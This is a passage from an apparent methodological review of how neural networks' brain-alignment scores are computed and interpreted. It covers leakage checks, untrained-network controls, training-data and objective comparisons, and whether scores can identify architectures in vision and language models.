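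Some of the findings that failed here hold up in other studies. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, studied about a hundred people with fMRI and a similar number with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Models that predicted words better had higher brain scores, with correlations of 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. They tested each architecture at many stages of training, whereas the 2021 study compared finished models, so part of this trend presumably reflects the difference between barely trained and fully trained networks. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, found a similar relationship in people who each heard five hours of stories, though they dispute that it is evidence that the brain's objective is prediction.

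The review also identified problems in the critique. The preprint had rescaled its features using the whole dataset, which lets a little information from the test set into the training set. It had also set every negative voxel score to zero before averaging. This makes a group of unpredictable voxels look slightly predictable, because negative scores no longer offset the positive scores that occur by chance. The published version rescales using only the training data and sets negative values to zero only after averaging over each participant's voxels. Its abstract also adds that many studies avoid these pitfalls.

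Jia's preprint, which tested language models on three other datasets, used even stricter controls. To pass its test of prediction, a model had to beat both a baseline of nuisance features and the best of eight further controls. Some preserved timing but destroyed content, such as model activations shifted along the recording or random features with the same autocorrelation. Others kept the words but changed their order or context. One control swapped the labels of the layers, so a model could fail simply because all its layers predicted the brain equally well.

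Even before the controls, only 35 of 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation between prediction and recording. That left little for timing and similar factors to explain, although they are the usual explanation when every model fails such a test. The scarcity of positive correlations suggests a problem with the features or the fitting at least as much as a problem with language models. About nine in ten comparisons also came from a single dataset.

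Requiring a model to beat the best of eight controls also makes small effects harder to detect. If all eight have the same true score and independent errors, the best one will score about 1.4 standard errors above it by chance. Jia checked that the procedure detects an artificial signal and simple responses to word onsets, but these are much easier to detect than sentence meaning, and the brain-to-brain comparisons did not include the prediction test. The list of controls is still useful if researchers report the result for each one separately, because a model that scores below shifted activations has a timing problem, while one that scores below only scrambled words may still be a good model of word meaning.

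### The checks in order

The order of the checks matters because some failures make later results impossible to interpret. For example, if neighbouring sentences have leaked into the test set, a comparison between word content and syntax cannot be interpreted. The last two checks apply only to particular claims.

| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Split | Hold out whole passages or stories, and choose the layer, penalty and scaling from training data alone | The score falls sharply compared with a shuffled split, or different layers come out best |
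| 2. Leakage | Score the autocorrelation model on exactly the same split | It scores above zero |
| 3. Signal | Compare the network with a prediction of the training average, and test for a known response such as word onsets | The network does no better than the average, or the known response does not appear |
| 4. Position, length and word rate | Fit these first, with their own penalty, then add the network | The network no longer improves predictions for held-out passages |
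| 5. Random weights | Put an untrained copy of the network through the same steps | It predicts something the features in check 4 do not, so either a nuisance feature is missing or the architecture contributes |
| 6. Word content | Add fixed word vectors, then repeat the analysis with scrambled sentences | The network adds nothing to the vectors, or scrambling leaves its score unchanged |
| 7. Pooling, for claims that one model beats another | Compare the last token, the average and the sum | The ranking of the models changes |
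| 8. Stimulus correlations, for claims about anticipation | Predict the audio recording in place of the brain | The audio also shows an effect before word onset |

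## Testing what training and its objective contribute

A network can pass every check on timing, length and word content even if its score comes from its architecture and not from anything it has learned. Researchers test for this by scoring an untrained copy of the network. The result is easiest to interpret when only the trained copy shows the effect. For example, *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* uses a copy of the image classifier VGG-16 with random weights to check that perceptual effects in the trained copy come from training. Interpretation is harder when the untrained copy also does well.

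### How random weights can score well

A high score from an untrained network has three common explanations. The architecture may organise its input in a useful way, as a convolutional layer does by applying the same filters at every position. The stimuli may differ in a simple property, such as brightness or sentence length, that almost any network preserves. Or the regression may be flexible enough to predict brain responses from random features.

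Flexibility is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a brain area responds to the difference in brightness between the left and right halves of an image, whichever half is brighter. No weighted sum of the two brightnesses gives this response, but the outputs of two units, one computing max(0, left − right) and the other max(0, right − left), add up to it exactly. If a unit's two weights point in a random direction, they have a 1 in 18 chance of being within 10 degrees of the first unit's weights, and the same chance for the second's. A layer of five random units has about a 5 per cent chance of containing a close match to both, and a layer of a hundred has a 99 per cent chance. The regression then gives weight only to the matching pair, so the larger layer scores well without any training to compare the two halves.

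| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The architecture supplies useful structure | Keep the regression and the number of units the same but change the wiring, for example by removing pooling | The untrained score falls |
| The stimuli carry simple regularities | Fit the simple features first, then add the untrained network | The network improves nothing |
| The regression is flexible | Cut the number of units available to the regression | The untrained score falls much more than the trained one |

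More than one explanation can be true at once. Untrained GPT-2's score came from sentence length and position, but only because its architecture turns both into activations that a regression can use.

### Untrained networks in vision

*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compares trained and untrained copies of AlexNet in three streams of the human visual system. With a linear readout, the trained and untrained correlations were 0.180 and 0.091 in the ventral stream, 0.179 and 0.096 in the lateral stream, and 0.232 and 0.120 in the dorsal stream. The untrained copy reached about half the trained copy's correlation in each stream, or about a quarter of its explained variance, so training helped about equally in all three by this measure. A second measure, more sensitive to the particular dimensions along which each system's responses vary,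 gave trained networks 0.187 in the ventral stream but only 0.047 and 0.058 in the other two, close to the untrained baseline.

Networks with random weights tend to match early visual areas better than late ones. An abstract reposted by Lifeboat as *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports this pattern for random convolutional networks, provided they are complex enough. The evidence on inferior temporal cortex (IT) is less consistent. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) compared two versions of AlexNet and attributed more of the match to architecture than to learned weights. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) compared nine architectures on 62 object images and attributed the match to training and fitting.

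In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner made a strong case for the importance of architecture by comparing dozens of wide networks with random weights to recordings from monkeys and humans. The best networks shrank the image by pooling neighbouring positions while adding more filters at each stage. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, these networks came close to classic pretrained models. Extra width also makes a regression more flexible, but they found that widening other architectures helped much less, so the architecture is a more likely explanation than the regression. The match could still depend on simple image regularities, because random filters followed by pooling respond to local contrast and texture.

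*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random-weight networks that outscore pretrained classifiers in both regression and RSA. However, an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for alignment with brain data, so they can't serve as an untrained control even though their weights are random.

An apparent advantage for random weights in V1 shows how much can depend on preprocessing. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), a small convolutional network matched fMRI responses better under RSA before training than after it. The untrained network classified images at chance (10 per cent correct), while the trained one reached 75 per cent. The paper ruled out uncalibrated normalisation layers as the cause. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) then traced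 the result to another cause and revised their own earlier claim.

The voxels' average responses form a profile common to all the images. If the researcher leaves this profile in the data and uses correlation distance, the RDM mostly reflects how strongly each image drives the region, which in V1 depends on contrast. Overall response strength dominates the untrained network's RDM even more than the trained network's, so the untrained network's RDM agrees better with the brain's. Subtracting the session's average profile cut the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset of eight people, its advantage was 0.116 with the profile left in, and removing the differences in response strength turned this into a deficit of 0.009. With ridge regression, the trained network did better in both datasets at every grid size.

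Neither network did well, though. In the ridge analysis, a baseline made only of brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than every network, with a sixteenth as many predictors. V1 scores at this level are therefore poor evidence for anything more elaborate than sensitivity to contrast. The networks were small and trained on tiny images, so the result may not extend to better networks. Leutenegger also reports that 24 of 88 predictions written down in advance failed.

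When a trained network predicts brain responses no better than an untrained one, the researcher may also have trained the wrong network. In *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?* (2019), Cadena and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in four visual areas of the mouse. An image classifier predicted the responses about equally well with trained and with random weights. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* later reported, on other recordings, that a trained VGG-16 reached 56 per cent of the consistency between animals, while the best models reached 90 per cent. Those models were shallower, used low-resolution images and learned without category labels. Their architecture also differs from VGG-16's, so the improvement can't all be credited to training, but it shows that the earlier comparison was a poor guide to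 how well a trained network could predict the responses.

### A shallow attention network with random weights

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, looked for the parts of an untrained transformer that let it predict the human language system. They first selected language-selective units, much as neuroscientists locate the language network in a person. Their university's announcement, EPFL's *New preprint* (2024), identifies these parts as tokenisation, which divides text into word fragments, and aggregation, which mixes information across the fragments. The researchers used these to build SUMA, a shallow attention network with random weights. EPFL describes SUMA's alignment with brain and behavioural data as state of the art and adds that its output is a useful input for language modelling.

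Both parts also carry simple features well. A random network gives each fragment its own random vector, and mixing these vectors gives roughly a list of the words in the sentence. A regression can learn from this list which words go with strong responses. The number of fragments also tracks sentence length. Using only language-selective units may not filter out these features, because nonwords usually break into more fragments than words, and a random unit could respond to that difference.

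Two controls would help. The first would fit length, position and word identity before adding SUMA, and the second would score a plain average of random word vectors, without attention. If SUMA improved on both for held-out passages, its attention would be contributing something beyond which words a sentence contains and how long it is.

### Why an architectural match is not a learned role

If SUMA passed both controls, that would show that a particular way of combining words produces some of the structure in the brain's responses without any training on language. It would not show that SUMA contains a part that does what the language network does in comprehension. On Cummins's account, a part has a function relative to a capacity of the whole system. A language model with random weights can't understand text or usefully predict it, so its layers can't contribute to either ability. Likewise,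 the layers of the image network that matched V1 but classified at chance can't contribute to an ability to classify images.

An untrained network has some capacities, and a more modest analogy can refer to those. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* tested an untrained VGG-16 with objects that shifted, changed size or rotated. Its pattern of accuracy at telling the objects apart became more like that of rats from layer to layer. Convolution and pooling might therefore play the same role as some part of the rat's visual system in coping with such changes. A researcher could test this by removing the pooling and checking whether the network loses its tolerance to them.

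Brains also have structure before experience, shaped by evolution, so an architectural analogy could be about an innate role. But an innate role requires the same evidence as a learned one. Training can also give a component a new role without changing its brain score much, because later layers may learn to rely on information the component already carried.

### Changing what the network learns from

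A random network differs from a trained one in many respects, including the size and spread of its activations, so another kind of control is a network trained on something else. Parra compared three transformers trained to fill in missing items in protein sequences with text models trained to fill in missing words. The brain data came from six people reading 243 sentences from the passage dataset. The protein models scored at most 0.03 of the noise ceiling, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. Parra concludes that exposure to language is critical.

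The gap may partly reflect the input the protein models received. Their vocabularies consist mainly of letters for amino acids, and Parra does not discuss how they encode English. If many words became the same "unknown" symbol, the models had no sentences to represent, regardless of what they had learned in training. Parra also doesn't mention keeping each passage's sentences in the same fold during cross-validation. If passages were split, leakage between neighbouring sentences would raise the scores of text models but do little for a model whose representations don't distinguish the topics. A better control would keep a text vocabulary and change only the training text.

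Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) come closer to this in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and they held out whole scanning runs. Two of their language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same architecture and size. About 90 per cent of LLaMA-2's training text was English, and about 55 per cent of Baichuan2's was Chinese. The table gives both models' scores as fractions of the noise ceiling, with a multilingual model for comparison.

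| Model | Main training language | English | Chinese | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | Many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Of the two matched models, one predicts the English recordings better and the other predicts the Chinese recordings better. The English and Chinese recordings came from different institutions, but that can't explain the reversal, because both models predicted the same recordings in each language. Timing and word rate can't easily explain it either, since they are the same for both models. Training therefore supplies something specific to the language that people hear, and the reversal is much stronger evidence that training contributes than a comparison with random weights.

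The swap doesn't show what that contribution is. A model trained mostly on English may represent Chinese words poorly, and fixed word vectors trained on each language might produce the same pattern. Guo and colleagues also report that scores fall with the grammatical distance between languages, even after they allow for the training data. With only three languages, that analysis has about one degree of freedom left, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for a larger study. Their abstract describes English as Baichuan2's worst language, but French scores slightly lower in their results.

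Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, allow a finer comparison because the architecture and vocabulary stay fixed. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) scored ten checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, on the same *Little Prince* recordings, averaged over participants. They tracked the difference between the left- and right-hemisphere scores, which cancels any nuisance feature that affects both hemispheres equally. The difference also matters because language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, yet early language models predicted both hemispheres about equally well.

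The left-hemisphere advantage appeared abruptly at around 10 billion tokens. Over the same interval, the model acquired formal linguistic competence, meaning knowledge of a language's rules and patterns rather than the ability to use language to reason about the world. For example, it began to assign a higher probability to "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" than to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and the text it generated became well formed. It learned to match brackets earlier, and its performance on arithmetic, world knowledge and reasoning followed different courses. The absolute brain score also starts to rise before grammatical performance does, according to a 2025 study that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier cite.

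Neighbouring checkpoints differ by a factor of about 2.5 in the amount of training, and the generated text changes between 5 and 13 billion tokens, which is roughly one such step. Anything else the model learned in that step would coincide with the asymmetry just as well. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English, so its grammar developed later in French and Chinese. The asymmetry also appeared later in the replications with French and Chinese listeners. A cause that depended only on the amount of training would have produced it at the same time in all three languages. The model presumably learned French and Chinese words later too, so vocabulary remains a rival explanation. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that syntax alone drives brain scores.

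### From a score to an objective

Some researchers go further and infer that networks and brains match because they share an objective. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain continually predicts its input and uses the errors to update its predictions. Since language models learn by predicting words, their success at predicting brain activity seems to support the theory.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) found that a language model's activations predicted brain responses to a story better when combined with information about words further ahead in the story. The information that improved predictions for frontal and parietal areas was more distant and more abstract than the information that improved them for temporal areas. They concluded that the brain makes predictions at several levels and timescales, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict only nearby words.

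Antonello and Huth think instead that next-word training works because it discovers features useful for almost anything one might do with language. To continue "the keys to the cabinet", a network has to keep track of the plural subject, as does a listener who only wants to understand the sentence. They found that skill at next-word prediction was neither the only nor the best explanation of which representations matched the brain. Within a single language model, the representations that best predicted the next word were worse models of the brain than some others.

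Under both accounts, better language models should have higher brain scores, so that trend isn't evidence for one over the other. The comparison within a model is harder for a simple predictive account to explain, because brain scores should be highest in the layers where next-word prediction is best. A defender can reply that the brain predicts meanings instead of exact words, and that a network's last layers are too specialised in choosing a word. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can no longer cite next-word accuracy as straightforward evidence for predictive coding.

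As with brain activity before a word begins, correlations within the story, rather than forecasting, could explain the benefit of adding future words to the encoding model. In brain areas that combine information over long stretches of a story, more distant future words would then improve predictions of activity even if those areas processed only past words. Unexpected turns in a story could separate the two explanations. If listeners are forecasting, features of the expected continuation should predict brain activity before the turn better than features of the actual one, because listeners can forecast only what the story so far makes likely. If the actual continuation does better, correlation within the story is the more likely cause.

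Comparing networks with different objectives is more direct, provided that little else differs. In Parra's comparison, the best next-word model scored 0.65, and the best models trained to fill in missing words scored 0.46. Parra infers from this difference that word-by-word training makes next-word models more faithful to human processing. But the best next-word model has 2.7 billion weights, and the fill-in models have at most 340 million. Parra also averaged over all tokens for the next-word models but used a single special token for the others. In Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis, changing the pooling alone removed most of a similar advantage.

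Work on vision also suggests that a specific objective may matter less than the features it produces. Passi (2025) found that an initial phase of unsupervised learning on a relatively small set of images strongly improved a convolutional network's predictions of fMRI responses in visual cortex, before the network had learned any task. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that networks whose dimensions recur more widely in other networks, including ones with different objectives, tend to predict macaque IT better (a correlation of 0.74).

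Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for signs of the objective in the layers of a single network. They used the same *Little Prince* recordings in English, Mandarin and French, held out whole runs, and scored each of the twelve layers of multilingual BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They then compared the profile of brain scores across layers with two other profiles:

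- Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to a word. It is low where a layer predicts the text well.
- Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the activations effectively vary. A low value means that the layer has compressed its information.

Surprisal fell steadily through the network and dropped sharply in the last layer, while dimensionality peaked at layer ten. Neither followed the same pattern across layers as the brain scores.

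This is only weak evidence against prediction and compression as explanations. Most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most brain regions, even though CKA showed that the activations changed with depth, so there was little variation for either quantity to explain. Yang and colleagues also call the profile U-shaped but say the middle layers performed better, which would make it an inverted U. The network uses words on both sides of a gap and was given only one sentence at a time, so its surprisal is a poor estimate of the surprisal of someone following a story. The analysis therefore does not test the long-range predictions that Caucheteux and colleagues propose.

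The scores were also very low. Yang and colleagues' highest average for any of the large brain systems was 0.038, whereas Guo and colleagues report 0.172 for the same model and the same English recordings. Guo and colleagues scored voxels in the language network, while Yang and colleagues averaged over much larger areas, but this may not explain the whole difference.

Yang and colleagues' comparison with FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, is more informative. FastText equalled or slightly beat the network's last layer in all three languages. Context did add something, however. In 46 of 416 regions in English, the last layer explained variance that the network's own input vectors could not, while the input vectors explained nothing unique in any region. *The Little Prince* is also a simple story, and context may matter more in harder texts. Like the language models, FastText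 learns its vectors from which words appear near each other. But it only looks up these vectors when it processes the story, so its score can't come from making predictions as the story unfolds.

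## Judging ties between different networks and differences between equivalent ones

If brain scores reflect mechanism, networks with different mechanisms should get different scores, and networks with the same mechanism should get the same score. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing how the brain works, because they can inspect and alter the networks. Most checks so far have used image networks, and each prediction fails often enough to matter when interpreting a ranking.

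### Different networks, similar scores

According to Höfling and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues found in 2024 that networks with very different architectures can reach similar alignment with the brain. The most consistent influence on alignment was the variety of images a network had learned from.

Höfling and colleagues' own comparison of 47 vision models fits this finding. The table gives RSA scores in area V4 for five of their models, as fractions of the score between two people's brains.

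| Network | What it learned to do | V4 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, with labels | Classify varied photographs | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, without labels | Recognise altered copies of the same photographs | 0.44 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | Match images to captions | 0.43 |
| VGGT, a transformer | Predict a scene's three-dimensional structure | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 from the Taskonomy collection | Classify objects in indoor scenes | 0.13 |

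The first four networks differ in objective, architecture or both, but their scores are within 0.02 of each other. The last has the same architecture as the first and a similar task, but it learned only from indoor scenes, and its score is less than a third as high. In these examples, the score depends mainly on the training images, so it is little help to a researcher who wants to know which objective or architecture the brain shares.

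Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled their ten participants to compute a 95 per cent interval for the best model's average score in each region. They treated any model whose average fell inside that interval as effectively equivalent to the best. Most of the 19 regions had several such models.

The rule that two models tie when the interval around one's average contains the other's average probably finds too many ties. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.01 in each of ten participants, whose scores range from 0.10 to 0.30. The interval around A's average is several hundredths wide because participants differ so much, so it contains B's average and the rule declares a tie. Resampling the within-participant differences between the models would have detected A's advantage. A small, reliable difference may still mean little about mechanism, but that is a separate question from whether the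 difference exists.

The ranking of models also depends on the similarity measure, a finding for which Höfling and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2024), among others. Cloos and colleagues found the same in experiments with monkey recordings. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the scores can therefore often choose which model ranks first, so the measure should be chosen to suit the claim. For example, someone who claims only that a layer contains the information in a brain region should use regression and report that ranking, even if RSA ranks the models differently.

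### Scoring candidates against a known network

A tie between two networks could mean that they are equally good models of the brain, or that the method can't distinguish them. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tried to separate these possibilities. They began with 15 networks on Brain-Score, including convolutional networks and transformers. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. The exception was V1, where networks with known V1 properties built into their first stage clearly did better than the rest.

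They then replaced the brain with a target network that had the same design as one of six candidates. The candidates had very different designs: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. The target and its matching candidate had learned from the same images but started from different random weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the two were identical. A reliable method should give the matching candidate the highest score.

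With ridge regression, the matching candidate scored highest for most target layers, but a different architecture did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When ResNet18 was the target, for example, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, which would have led a researcher to infer feedback connections that ResNet18 does not have. With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, but some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the right one was an MLP-Mixer copy with weights identical to the target's.

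Han and colleagues summarise how well a score separates candidates with an identifiability index:

index = (score of the match − average score of the others) / (score of the match + average score of the others)

If the matching network scores 0.60 and the others average 0.50, the index is 0.09. If the others average 0.20, it is 0.50. The index was higher for deeper layers and for realistic images. It was lower for the textures and noise patterns that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, even when the target was an early layer. Those images came from an experiment designed to show what V2 adds to V1. They served that purpose well but are much less useful for telling arbitrary networks apart.

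These tests were easier than any comparison with a brain. The responses had no noise, the right answer was among the candidates, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units per layer, whereas brain recordings typically cover a few hundred sites. When every unit was included, the right architecture had the highest CKA score by a wide margin, so better recordings should help.

Researchers don't expect any candidate to have exactly the brain's architecture, so they ask broader questions, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers against three further targets that were not among the candidates. For many target layers, the two families' scores overlapped so much that their averages did not differ significantly. This happened in seven layers of one transformer with CKA, and in six layers of one ResNet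 with regression. A researcher who compared only one network from each family could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

A defender could answer that architecture is the wrong thing to recover. ResNet18 and CORnet-S may perform much the same computation at a higher level of description, and some theorists have argued that a recurrent network amounts to a ResNet whose layers share weights. On that view, their nearly equal scores are correct. Han and colleagues reply that ResNet18 doesn't share weights between layers. Their experiment doesn't rule out this defence, because it tested whether scores recover a network's wiring, not whether they recover a computation that two kinds of wiring might share. However, published claims about recurrence or attention in the brain are usually claims about wiring.

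AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better. If two networks with the same design and training images score no higher than a network and a brain, a network that shared the brain's architecture might not stand out in a ranking.

### The same outputs from different representations

The opposite check starts with networks that produce the same outputs and asks whether they get the same score. *Not all solutions are created equal* works this out for the simplest networks with a hidden layer, in which the output is

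ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are h = W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer. W₂ holds the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. If Q multiplies one unit's activation by ten, for example, the next layer gives that unit a tenth of the weight. Rescaling a unit this way usually changes an RSA score but does not affect the predictions of an unpenalised regression.

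The hidden layer can also carry properties of the input that the task does not need, as long as the output weights on them are zero or cancel out. This affects regression results, because a regression can give unneeded properties zero weight but cannot supply missing ones.

With both kinds of freedom, the hidden layer can take almost any form. The paper arranges the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy. In simulations, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on how many unneeded properties each carried. Whether the two networks computed the same function changed the average prediction quality only slightly.

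The freedom largely disappears if the network must tolerate random disturbances to its own weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

where X holds the P training inputs and c does not depend on the choice of solution. The first term is the total size of the hidden activations, and the second is the size of the output weights. Both matter because noise in the output weights gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and noise in the input weights gets multiplied by the output weights. A unit that carries an unneeded property does no harm while its output weight is exactly zero, but if that weight fluctuates, the property leaks into the output. The most robust networks therefore carry nothing extra, and all of them have the same similarity matrix. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data has this effect.

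Networks with nonlinear units can also behave the same way with different weights and hidden activations. The paper describes a network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, whose weights were then changed until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. Other changes preserved the output exactly for any input, such as adding units with no outgoing weights, or scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to match. These changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in their weights.

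The second prediction fails most clearly in the scaling case. The unit responds to the same things in the same proportions before and after the change, and it has the same effect on every later unit. Its function is the same by any reasonable standard, yet RSA can show a difference. An added unit with no outgoing weights has no function on Cummins's account, because it contributes to nothing the network does, but it still counts towards every distance in the RDM.

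### Moving the weights while holding the outputs still

Networks that researchers actually use are too complicated to analyse in this way. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, search for alternatives to a trained network step by step. They measure how far the altered network's outputs have drifted from the original's with

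L(θ) = ½ E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the altered ones, f for the network's output, and E for the average over a fixed set of inputs. At the original weights, L is zero. For a small change δ, it is approximately ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply L curves in each direction. Trained networks have a few directions in which L rises steeply and a great many in which it hardly rises at all.

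A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its hidden activation is ax and its output is abx, and both weights start at 1. Raising both by 0.1 changes the output by 21 per cent. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes the output by only 1 per cent, but the hidden activation grows by 10 per cent. Adjusting b slightly, to 0.909, restores the original output.

In networks with millions of weights, Huang and colleagues repeatedly take a step along the flat directions, correct the outputs, and recompute the flat directions at the new weights. They can also choose flat steps that raise or lower any quantity they can differentiate.

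In one experiment, researchers adjusted the 22 million weights of a vision transformer to make its representation less like the original. The weights changed by only 1.3 per cent, and accuracy at classifying photographs fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by CKA, the adjusted network was less similar to the original than any of the other trained models in the comparison were, and less similar than an untrained transformer was. Random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so the low similarity was not simply a result of damage to the network.

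They then changed a model's Brain-Score for macaque IT. Brain-Score's regression is hard to differentiate, so they raised or lowered a simpler ridge-based score and reported the official one. They started from the top model on the neural leaderboard, a transformer with 86 million weights. Its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719 while its top answer stayed the same on at least 94 per cent of images. That range, 0.101, was wider than the 0.074 spanned by seven architectures scored in the same way. The model's scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed.

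The range was 0.101 on the images and recording sites used to guide the steering, but only 0.039 on images and sites that were not used. About three-fifths of the change therefore did not generalize to new data, presumably because the steering partly fit peculiarities of the original images and sites, as a regression can fit noise.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the range within one network matches or exceeds the gap across architectures. This is true of the larger figure, but the seven architectures had not been tuned to these recordings, so the fairer figure to compare with 0.074 is 0.039, which is about half as large. A second model, the lowest-scoring of the seven, ranged from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images, but they do not mention new recording sites for that result.

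Even half the spread is enough to change a ranking. If two architectures differ by 0.03 on IT, the architecture may not be responsible, since a network's score can move that far with almost no change in its classifications. But both ends of the range are extremes found by a deliberate search, and ordinary copies of one architecture, trained from different random weights, may vary much less. Training several copies of each architecture and reporting their spread would show how large a gap must be before it can be attributed to the architecture.

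The steering result also differs from the scaling case because the steered networks have different features inside, so the difference in their scores may reflect a real difference in mechanism. But the result does show that neither a network's function nor its architecture and training data determine its score. The networks also aren't perfectly equivalent. In small recurrent networks that performed a memory task, Huang and colleagues found alternatives that matched the original on ordinary trials but forgot sooner during long delays or recovered less well from disturbances. Unusual conditions like these can distinguish mechanisms that look the same on ordinary test inputs.

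### Whether hard tasks force a shared solution

The second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2024) offers a general answer to worries about multiple solutions, called the contravariance principle. Many mechanisms can perform an easy task, but every further demand rules some of them out, so a hard enough task leaves few. Recognising objects despite changes in position, lighting and background is hard, and if only a few mechanisms can do it, a network that succeeds has a good chance of using the same mechanism as the brain. Ties among good networks are then unsurprising, because the networks have arrived at much the same solution.

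The argument assumes that the brain and the network have the same task, and that the remaining solutions resemble one another in the respect that the analogy concerns. The two-layer linear networks show that whether the second assumption holds depends on the measure. When a task requires every property of the input, no solution can carry anything extra. The equations in *Not all solutions are created equal* then imply that the hidden layer of any solution is a linear transform of any other's, so an unpenalised regression predicts one perfectly from the other. This is the convergence that the principle predicts, in a form that could be detected with Cao and Yamins's linear maps. But Q is still free, so the RDMs can differ as much as before. The hidden layer of a network trained on a different function that also requires every property would be a linear transform of these too, so a perfect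 score doesn't show that two networks compute the same function. Real networks are not linear, but regression might similarly fail to distinguish functions wherever layers preserve most of their input.

Huang and colleagues tested how task difficulty affects the number of alternative solutions by training convolutional networks to sort images into more or fewer categories. With more categories, a smaller fraction of directions were flat, and moving along them harmed performance more, as the principle predicts. Wider networks had a larger fraction of flat directions, so adding units loosens the constraint that difficulty imposes. Even the smallest network on the hardest version of the task kept a large fraction.

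Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that models' representations become more alike as the models grow and their tasks get harder, because all are approaching a shared representation of reality. If brains are approaching it too, similarity between networks and brains needs no special explanation. Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger models are more biased towards simple solutions, which would make them converge even where the task allows other solutions.

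*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, is the largest test of whether better models are more brain-like. It compares 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people who looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received a caption for each. Alignment, measured with a version of CKA, correlated with benchmark performance at 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

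Differences in benchmark performance accounted for about 79 per cent of the variance in alignment among language models and 28 per cent among vision models. The ordering of the models was almost the same for all four people, so chance differences between recordings can't explain the trend. But CKA depends partly on how a model's activity is spread over its dimensions, and this property of the model alone could produce the same ordering for every brain. Repeating the analysis with the brain responses assigned to the wrong photographs would show how much of the ordering remains without any real match between model and brain.

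The 36 models behind the language result are far from independent, because many belong to a few families, such as Llama and Qwen, and some are altered versions of others. Shen and colleagues also put each caption into a chat prompt and used only the activations at the last token. Models with more training on such prompts may encode the caption's meaning more reliably at that token, and the same training would improve their benchmark scores. Averaging activations over the caption's own tokens would test this.

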